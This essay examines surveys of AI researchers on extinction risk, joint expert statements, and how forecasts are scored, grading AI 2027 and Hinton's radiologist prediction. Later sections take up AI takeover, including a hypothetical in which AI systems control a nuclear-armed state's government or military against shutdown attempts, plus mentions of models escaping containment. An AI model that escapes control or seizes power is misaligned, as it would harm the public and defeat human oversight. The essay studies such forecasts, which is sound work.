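The widely reported figure of a 5% chance of extinction comes from a survey that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to every author they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for taking part. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded. Grace repeated the survey in 2024, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 she wrote that the results would be out "soon".

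*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that a team at University College London ran in the summer of 2024. The team invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and paid none of them. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with only 11% in the UK, though people sometimes call it a British survey. They named their main worry in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories.

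The two most recent studies used smaller groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates, read one another's anonymous reasons and then revise their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel it picked from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The figures in the last row below come from its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

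| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they had to give | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors at six AI venues, October 2023 | the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers, June–July 2024 | the one thing about AI that most worries them | 3.4% named existential risk |
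| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | the probability, for each of 24 risks, of a catastrophe within five years | mean of at least 10% for 18 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | its expert panel, May–June 2026 | the probability that an AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

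O'Donovan's team presents the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. That figure is a share of people, whereas the 5% median is the probability that the middle respondent gave. The 3.4% therefore doesn't show that the other 97% don't believe in the risk, or that the 5% median is a mistake.

You can't infer the share of researchers who name existential risk as their top worry from the median probability they give for extinction, or the reverse. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and all feel certain that AI will flood elections with lies, all 100 may name misinformation as their top worry. The median probability would then be 5%, and the share naming existential risk would be zero. If instead three researchers put extinction at 90% and think of little else, while the other 97 put it at zero, 3% would name existential risk and the median probability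 would be zero.

The 2023 respondents look rather like the first group. When Grace's team asked how much concern various prospects deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Yet 58% also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction.

The London result does refute the claim that AI researchers as a group are preoccupied with extinction, but the exact share depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team also put 4.0% of respondents under "alignment and control" and 1.0% under "disempowerment", and some of them may have had the same disaster in mind. Because one answer could go into as many as three categories, the three shares together cover at most 8.4% of respondents. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, grants that the 3% "doesn't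 tell the full story" and that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

O'Donovan's team reports a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives 4% for the same survey. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). Grace's 15% response rate counts everyone who entered any answer, and 14% of those invited reached the end. The fairest comparison is therefore between completion rates, about 14% against 5%.

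A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. If everyone who ignored Grace's invitation would have answered zero, the true median would be zero, but she has some good evidence against a difference that large. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't tell that extinction would come up, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so campaigners can't have produced that figure. Women were only about two-thirds as likely as others to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. All this makes a large distortion unlikely, though Grace is defending her own work, and some refusals probably did reflect opinions. Of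 the twelve people who told her in 2024 why they had declined, two partly wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

Self-selection can be much worse than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard audience's answers to nearly the same question before a talk on the subject. The median was about 50%, ten times that of Grace's respondents. The Harvard question added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded, and it was asked two years later, but most of the gap probably comes from who attends such talks.

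There is also no agreed list of AI experts. Grace's team surveyed authors at top conferences, while the London team included social scientists who study AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed conference authors and presenters, and included conferences for underrepresented groups so that it could compare men's and women's views. Those views sometimes differed, so an organiser can shift a survey's result by choosing which conferences to include. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel in 2025, 119 members worked on AI policy and 76 were computer scientists. That mix is sensible for questions about society, but a reporter who attributes the panel's median to "AI scientists" is wrong about whose views it reflects.

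### How the wording changes the answer

Grace's team gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10% that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause such an outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. No individual contradicted herself, since nobody saw both versions, but the extra words doubled the median, perhaps by bringing a particular story to mind.

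Examples can also lower estimates. Grace's team cites a study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this effect explains her results, because someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would enter 5.

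Experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave only 1% by 2030, even assuming rapid progress. Much of the difference comes from how the two studies defined "catastrophe." The institute required the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. Saeri's team required only a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would pass that threshold without anyone dying. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

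People who run surveys can also misreport what they asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say, when the time came, that the rapid scenario fitted best. A panelist could answer 23% while being sure that those colleagues would be wrong. After readers objected, the institute rewrote its report to match the question. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar result in the words of the question, as the probability that most panelists will *agree* that human-level AI exists.

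### Median and mean

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of extinction, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 35, 80

The median is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth answers, which is 5%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%. Grace's team found the same median and mean. The four highest answers account for 145 of the 162 points. If the person who said 80 had said 10, the mean would drop to 9.2% and the median would stay the same.

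The median describes a typical respondent, and a few careless or extreme answers have little effect on it. The mean suits someone who has to act and doesn't know which of the ten to believe. If she thinks each is equally likely to have the right estimate, her own probability should give each answer a weight of one-tenth, which produces the mean. A speaker who reports what "the average expert" believes without saying which average she used leaves listeners to assume one or the other.

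Other accurate summaries of the 2023 survey sound quite different. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding AI research. Someone warning the public and someone reassuring it can therefore both quote the survey correctly and leave opposite impressions. Neither can properly say that most AI researchers expect extinction, or that hardly any take it seriously. Both could say, "In 2023, the median researcher who answered put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, and the answers ranged very widely." The date is needed because the models those researchers had in mind are now three years old.

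### What AI expertise is worth on this question

Even a perfect survey would measure only what AI researchers believe. How much weight those beliefs deserve depends on what researchers learn about social catastrophe by building AI systems. They learn a good deal about one part of it, such as how reliably developers can make a model follow a rule. But whether a dangerous model leads to mass death also depends on armies, hospitals, power grids and how quickly governments notice trouble, and machine learning researchers have no special training in any of these.

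Some experts may also lack part of the technical background. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many people who are highly skilled at machine learning have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. It also contrasts two computer scientists who know a great deal about AI, Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and LeCun puts it at effectively zero, so at least one of them is badly wrong.

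Grace's best defence of her survey also weakens the survey as expert testimony. If people who can barely remember thinking about AI risk give the same median of 5% as everyone else, then concerned activists didn't inflate the median, but expertise didn't produce it either. Many respondents may have chosen a number that felt suitably small.

Direct evidence on accuracy is limited. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of prediction, did about equally well on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Those were near-term questions, so the result doesn't show who is right about extinction, but it makes it hard to argue that subject experts should get the last word because they predict better.

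Experts and superforecasters can differ widely on the chance of a distant catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 people chosen by the institute because they disagreed. The worried group, all subject experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Because the participants were chosen for their disagreement, the gap doesn't show that knowledge of AI makes people worry. Experts and superforecasters were closer in the institute's 2026 panel when asked whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

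AI researchers are therefore good witnesses to what the systems do and how well anyone controls them. Their overall probabilities deserve some weight, but much less than an oncologist's prognosis, which rests on thousands of earlier patients. Grace's more modest claim for her results seems right. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, which, if true, would have been a strong reason to relax. The survey shows that this is false, even if every number in it is a poor forecast.

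### What a signature asserts

Unlike anonymous survey respondents, people who sign a joint statement put their names and reputations behind it. Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" dangers like pandemics and nuclear war.

A signatory asserts that there is a real risk of extinction from AI, that people can reduce it, and that doing so deserves the kind of attention that pandemics and nuclear war get. She can still think extinction is very unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But she would contradict herself if she said there was no such risk. Saying that nothing could reduce it would be nearly as bad, because it makes no sense to give priority to a hopeless task. The word "alongside" doesn't imply that the three risks are equally probable.

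The list also doesn't show what most experts think, because it counts the people who signed but not those who read it and declined. Grace's team collected about 21,800 names from one year's papers at six venues, so even several hundred signatures from that group would be a small percentage. A writer can accurately say "Hundreds of experts have said that AI extinction risk should be a global priority", but "Experts say AI is likely to wipe us out" is inaccurate, and the signatories aren't responsible for that claim.

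### Whether every signatory needs grounds

Perhaps the signatories assert the sentence as a group, and the group can have grounds that individual members lack. Jennifer Lackey, who defends the reasonableness norm, describes two kinds of group assertion in her 2021 book *The Epistemology of Groups*. In one, members coordinate their separate acts to convey something together, as when protesters each hold up one letter of a slogan. In the other, a spokesperson with the right authority speaks for the group. A company can assert through a spokesperson that its model is safe even if no employee believes it, which is one reason Lackey thinks groups can lie.

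The 2023 statement fits neither kind well, because its signatories had no common organisation or spokesperson and each endorsed the whole sentence. It is more natural to say that hundreds of people each asserted the same thing, in which case each needed to meet the norm. A chief executive who signs with his job title may also be speaking for his company, but an employee who lists her employer usually isn't, although readers may not notice the difference.

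The case for collective grounds is strongest when the relevant knowledge is spread across fields. A virologist may know what a malicious person could do with a pathogen, a security researcher how easily people get round a model's safeguards, and a political scientist how slowly governments react. None of them could defend a joint statement alone, but the reasonableness norm doesn't require that, because it can be reasonable to believe a colleague about her own subject. However, each must have heard the others' reasons or have good evidence that the others are reliable, and signing through a web form provides neither.

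It is legitimate to sign a statement because you trust other people's judgment, but doing so makes the list of signatories weaker evidence. If 300 people signed because they trusted the same five, their signatures add very little evidence beyond those of the five. Readers can't tell from a list how many signatories worked the question out for themselves.

### Later statements

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures and scientists launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. It cites warnings from "many experts" about losing control. That claim is easy to verify because "many" doesn't depend on how many experts disagree, but for the same reason readers learn little from it about the balance of opinion.

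A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton signed both this statement and the 2023 sentence, but this one commits its signatories to much more. A ban would be expensive, so the threshold for supporting one, K / (K + L) in the last section's terms, is higher than the threshold for supporting research. A person who puts the risk at 1% could easily sign the 2023 sentence and reasonably refuse to sign this one. The proposed ban would also depend partly on expert opinion. Somebody would have to decide which scientists count, what to ask them and how many must agree, and surveys have not settled any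 of these questions.

In October 2026, Hinton and about 400 other scientists signed a narrower statement calling for an international body to record containment failures and set standards for models able to hack. It assumes that such models can escape containment, which signatories can check against test results and incident reports. Signing it doesn't require a view about extinction, so more researchers can properly do so.

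### Whether researchers should sign

A short joint statement can encourage researchers to speak up by showing those who kept quiet because they thought they were alone that others share their view. This answers part of Leahy and Alfour's complaint about hidden views. A joint statement also lets people who disagree about probabilities and remedies state the one thing they agree on, much as Ward and Creel advise scientific teams to do. And because it is a single signed sentence, a journalist is less likely to garble it than a long interview.

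The 2023 statement is a single sentence and gives no evidence, so by itself it doesn't meet Gerken's rule that scientists should tell the public how strong their evidence is. Readers who don't know what probability the signatories had in mind will supply their own, and a list of professors' names makes the risk look like an established finding. Many of those professors are no better placed than an economist or a general to judge how a society would cope with a dangerous AI. Letters from sceptics calling the fears baseless have the same problems.

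Refusing to sign can also mislead people. If everyone who put the risk at 2% refused for fear that readers would assume 50%, only the most alarmed would sign, and the list would mislead people more. A researcher does better to sign whatever she would be willing to say alone, and to publish her own estimate and reasons where a reporter can find them. For example, anyone who wonders what Hinton meant by "risk" when he signed in 2023 can look up his estimate of 10% to 20% and his admission that it is a wild guess.

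## How forecasts are held to account, and what scoring has shown about AI

Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is on record, but readers who look it up can't tell how far to trust it. Weather forecasters had the same problem with their own numbers and dealt with it by scoring their forecasts against what happened. Others have since scored forecasts about politics, economics and AI.

A forecaster begins with an event, a date and *resolution criteria*, which are conditions fixed in advance that settle whether the event happened. "AI will get good at maths" is too vague. "An AI system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 31 December 2025" is much better, though it doesn't specify who marks the answers or whether the system gets the same time limit as human contestants. The forecaster then states a probability. When the date comes, someone else checks the criteria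 and calculates a score, which goes into a public record beside other forecasters' scores on the same questions. As the record grows, people trust the forecaster more or less. *Forecast-like accountability* means asking the same of researchers who speak in public.

### Scoring a probability

Let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The *Brier score* is

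(p − o)²

and lower is better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. The *logarithmic score* is

−ln p if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

which is also better when lower. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event happens that one person called 10% likely and another called 1% likely, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, which are fairly close. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6. Anybody who gave it a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, and no later success can repair the average.

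Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by stating her true credence. For the Brier score this takes three lines to prove. Suppose her credence is q and she states p. She thinks the event will happen with probability q, so the score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

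Many scoring rules that seem natural fail this test. If the penalty were just the distance between p and o, a forecaster with a credence of 10% would expect a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8p, which she would minimize by saying 0%. A contest that rewards only first place has a similar fault even with the Brier score, because a contestant who is unlikely to win may improve her chances by exaggerating. Scoring also won't keep a speaker from exaggerating if she cares more about getting a headline than about her score.

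### Two forecasters and five questions

The two forecasters below are invented, but the outcomes are real. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives year-end results of 82% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and 40.7% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives a best score of 81% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and annualized revenue of about $20 billion for OpenAI.

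| By the end of 2025 | Happened? | Dora says | Dora's Brier score | Felix says | Felix's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold level at the Olympiad | yes | 30% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.16 |
| AI scores 75% on Cybench | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| AI scores 50% on FrontierMath | no | 20% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.36 |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | no | 40% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.36 |
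| OpenAI's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion | yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.15 | | 0.24 |

Dora also wins on the logarithmic score, by 0.45 to 0.67, in spite of her bad miss on the Olympiad.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. Events that a calibrated forecaster calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Felix is perfectly calibrated, since he gave all five events a 60% chance and three of them happened, but his forecasts didn't indicate which three. Similarly, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning in a city where it rains on 30% of days is calibrated, but her forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Felix scored 0.24, or 0.6 × 0.4, which is the score for giving every event the overall frequency of 60%. Dora scored better because she could tell the cases apart, giving an average of 67%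 to the events that happened and 30% to the others.

Five questions are too few to show whether Dora is calibrated. She gave a different probability for each one, and a checker would need dozens of forecasts near each value.

### Weather forecasters and political experts

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed his score in 1950. He worried that forecasters would adjust their forecasts to suit the scoring method, and he wanted one that gave them no reason to. Weather was well suited to scoring because forecasters find out each day whether they were right.

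The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the same thing on politics. From the 1980s to 2003 he collected over 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics professionally. He reported in a 2005 book that they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own fields than well-read outsiders, and the experts journalists called most often were, if anything, less accurate than the rest. Tetlock also recorded how people explained their misses. Some said they had nearly been right, had only got the timing wrong, or had been right to err on the side of overestimating the danger. Because the forecasts were written down with dates, he could still count them as misses.

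The next results were more encouraging. In 2011 an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services began a four-year forecasting tournament, which a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won with volunteers. After the first year the team picked out its top 2%, whom it called superforecasters, and they stayed ahead in later years, which luck alone would not explain. Scoring can therefore identify people who are skilled at forecasting, at least on questions that look ahead about a year, as most of the tournament's did.

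Scoring also seems to improve forecasting. In an experiment that Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues published in 2017, more than a thousand forecasters spent ten months accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, both, or neither. Those held accountable in any way forecast more accurately than those who weren't, and accountability for accuracy helped more than accountability for reasoning. But people accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing what they knew, and their notes made others more accurate.

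### What forecasters got wrong about AI

Subject experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament, four of which were about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the result that occurred.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
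|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treated as four yes-or-no questions, these answers give average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. The four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because whatever made language models improve faster than expected raised all the scores together. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply sceptical of all new technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected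 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Individual participants also did worse than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts did much better than a typical participant, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

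The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and the risks they assigned to the distant future. Such records are therefore of little help in judging warnings about extinction.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers the 18 months to October 2026. Benjamin Todd lists his own misses in detail, which is useful because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that steers people into careers such as AI safety, and might be expected to favour those who predicted fast progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most of the panel he belonged to. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion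 by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen would have had fairly accurate forecasts.

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, so his Brier score would be 0.86 if the solution holds up. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in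 July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Some forecasters came closer. Epoch AI checked a survey that had asked people, about a year ahead, to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, and Lifland and Kokotajlo add that they were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. So "almost everyone underestimated it" is a fair description of longer-range forecasts and of revenue forecasts, but less so of forecasts made one year ahead by people who followed the benchmarks closely.

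These results undermine the common reassurance that warnings about AI rest on industry hype about its progress, but they give much less support to the warnings themselves. All of the large misses concern what AI systems can do or how much money they earn, and Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on output or employment by now. Someone may correctly predict that a machine will soon solve a Millennium problem and still be wrong that it will then seize power.

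### Grading a whole scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. It gives one path without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead compared the pace of events with the story's. For example, in the story the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

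In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace, and counting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They averaged by category instead and reported the lower figure. A piece in the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that even 65% was generous, because the most important part of the scenario is how much AI speeds up its own development, and the graders themselves put that effect at 17% of what they had predicted.

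By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. They disclosed that they had also dropped some older predictions from the count, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. Their biggest error was on a survey measure of how much the public was thinking about AI, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year before. That may well be true, but a forecaster who can replace the measure after seeing the result can always avoid a bad score.

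In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which is five months *ahead* of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this under a 4% chance. If METR is right, that forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.92. But the outcome it is scored against is itself an estimate, and METR's staff said they wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

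These graders deserve credit for recording and grading their predictions and publishing their errors, which very few people on either side of the argument have done. But they are grading their own work, and some of their forecasts are so wide that nothing that happens soon could show them to be wrong. In August, Lifland's central 80% range for when AI will replace a leading company's software engineers ran from June 2027 to October 2070. An honest forecaster who is very unsure should give a wide range, but she will learn little if the outcome falls inside it.

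### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. According to a doctor writing in The New Republic, he said it was "just completely" obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both dates have passed. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that radiologists are still in demand and that the San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 of the technologists who operate the scanners.

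Jensen Huang's main example in his case against Hinton is Hinton's forecast about radiologists. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026) reports Huang as saying that Hinton had predicted the complete replacement of radiologists within five years, and that this had proved absurdly wrong. In the same interview, Huang said that AI now analyses scans better than people can, and that hospitals need more doctors because AI has sped up the reading. On Huang's account, then, Hinton's claim that AI would do better than radiologists may have come true, at least for reading images, while his claim that it would replace them failed. Because the forecast had no resolution criteria, each man can choose the version that suits him.

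AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Tetlock's experts used the excuse about timing so often that readers should be wary of it, but Hinton did at least admit an error, and he replaced the old prediction with a more modest one, that radiologists working with AI will do most of the reading. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard the original remark, separates the prediction about reading scans, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice to stop training doctors, which depended on many things that weren't. Only the prediction can be scored, but the advice did harm too, since the doctor in The New Republic knows people who chose other careers because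 of such talk.

One famous miss is weaker evidence about a forecaster than Huang suggests. Suppose a good forecaster's confident predictions come true 80% of the time and a poor one's 50% of the time, and a given forecaster is equally likely to be either. After a single miss, the chance that he is a good one falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. If he turns out to have made ten predictions and missed two, the chance rises to 87%. Huang pointed to one miss and Hinton answered with one hit, the rogue agents that used to sound like science fiction, but neither gave Hinton's full record.

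### Questions that are worth answering

The website Metaculus collects probability forecasts from the public on thousands of questions with set dates. When critics said its forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI were "near chance", its staff replied that this was true only of a small subset of the questions, and that its AI forecasts overall clearly beat naive guesses.

One Metaculus question is whether "human-machine intelligence parity" will arrive before 2040, as measured by a two-hour exam. Three graduate students, one each from physics, mathematics and computer science, answer questions that a panel of interviewers has designed to favour them. Parity arrives if a machine taking the same exam outscores at least two of the three. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the critics who thought that a machine could pass without much else changing. Events have supported them, since AI that has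 solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics would be a strong favourite to pass, yet Todd finds no large effect on jobs or output so far. A person who answered "95%" made a sensible forecast about the exam, but a journalist would be wrong to report it as a 95% chance of machines matching human intelligence.

The exam has a clear result, but questions closer to what people care about tend not to, so question writers rely on somebody's judgement. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Those numbers combine a forecast about machines with a forecast about Bostrom, who may apply a strict standard, change his mind or decline to say.

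Even simple measurements can be revised. Epoch AI first recorded the best OSWorld score for 2025 as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. If a forecasting question had been whether AI would reach 70% that year, the correction would have changed the answer from no to yes after people had drawn their conclusions. Careful question writers therefore name the source that will settle the question and the date on which its figure becomes final.

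### Christiano's warning as a forecast

To score Paul Christiano's Toronto claim of a "high risk" of takeover within three years, somebody would have to write it more like this:

> If no law or agreement forces the leading AI companies to stop or slow their work for six months or more before 9 November 2029, there is a 50% chance that AI systems will have taken power by that date. "Taken power" means that they have controlled the government or armed forces of a nuclear-armed country for 90 days, against its leaders' orders and despite attempts to shut them down. Five judges, named today, will decide by majority, with two of them chosen by people who doubt the risk.

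The 50% stands for Christiano's coin flip, and the date, the full-speed condition and the idea of systems that nobody can stop are also his. The 90 days, the nuclear-armed country and the judges are made up, and he might reject them all.

The rewriting turns "high" into a number and puts the condition where a reporter can't easily lose it. It also gives his critics a way to compete. Suppose a sceptic says 2%, companies go on at full speed, and in November 2029 nothing has happened. Christiano's Brier score is 0.25 and the sceptic's is 0.0004. An observer who had trusted them equally should now give Christiano's view a weight of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.98), or 34%. That is a real loss of credibility but far from a refutation, which seems about right for a man who said it was a coin flip. (If the takeover does happen, the judges may be in no position to announce it, a difficulty for the next section.)

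Some of the evidence could come in less than three years if Christiano added forecasts for earlier events that his story makes likely, such as an AI system that keeps running for a month outside its developer's control while engineers try to stop it. Lifland and colleagues do something similar by forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The date is good, but the criterion depends on a company's preference in a choice it never has to make, so a judge would need to settle on something observable, such as whether the company still hires researchers.

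The rewritten forecast loses a good deal of the original. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems are in charge, which they could achieve through money and persuasion without ever disobeying a general. The 90-day test would miss that. It would also count the capture of a single country as a takeover, although other governments might still win the country back. A catastrophe in December 2029 would count as a miss, though his audience would hardly feel misled. The rewritten version also omits his reasons, which a listener would need to judge whether 50% is sensible before the date arrives. If governments step in, as he hopes, the condition fails and the forecast is void, so he gets neither credit nor blame.

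## Which claims about AI risk cannot be scored

Christiano's rewritten warning could earn him a score in 2029 because it has a date, a condition and a panel of judges. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no such treatment would rescue a probability of human extinction by AI. They aren't against forecasting. They accept that some people are good at predicting elections, and they would like more forecasts of AI's benchmark scores and its effects on jobs. They object to governments relying on figures like "10%" for extinction, for these reasons:

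1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by deducing it from a theory, or by showing a record of good judgement.
2. There are no past cases like extinction by AI.
3. Nobody has a theory that yields the probability.
4. No record can show that somebody is good at estimating risks this rare.
5. So nobody can justify any particular figure to a sceptic, and governments shouldn't act on one.

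### Past cases and theories

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates the probability of a new one. Car insurers, for example, look at accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change their estimate by 20%, which they can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have used extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

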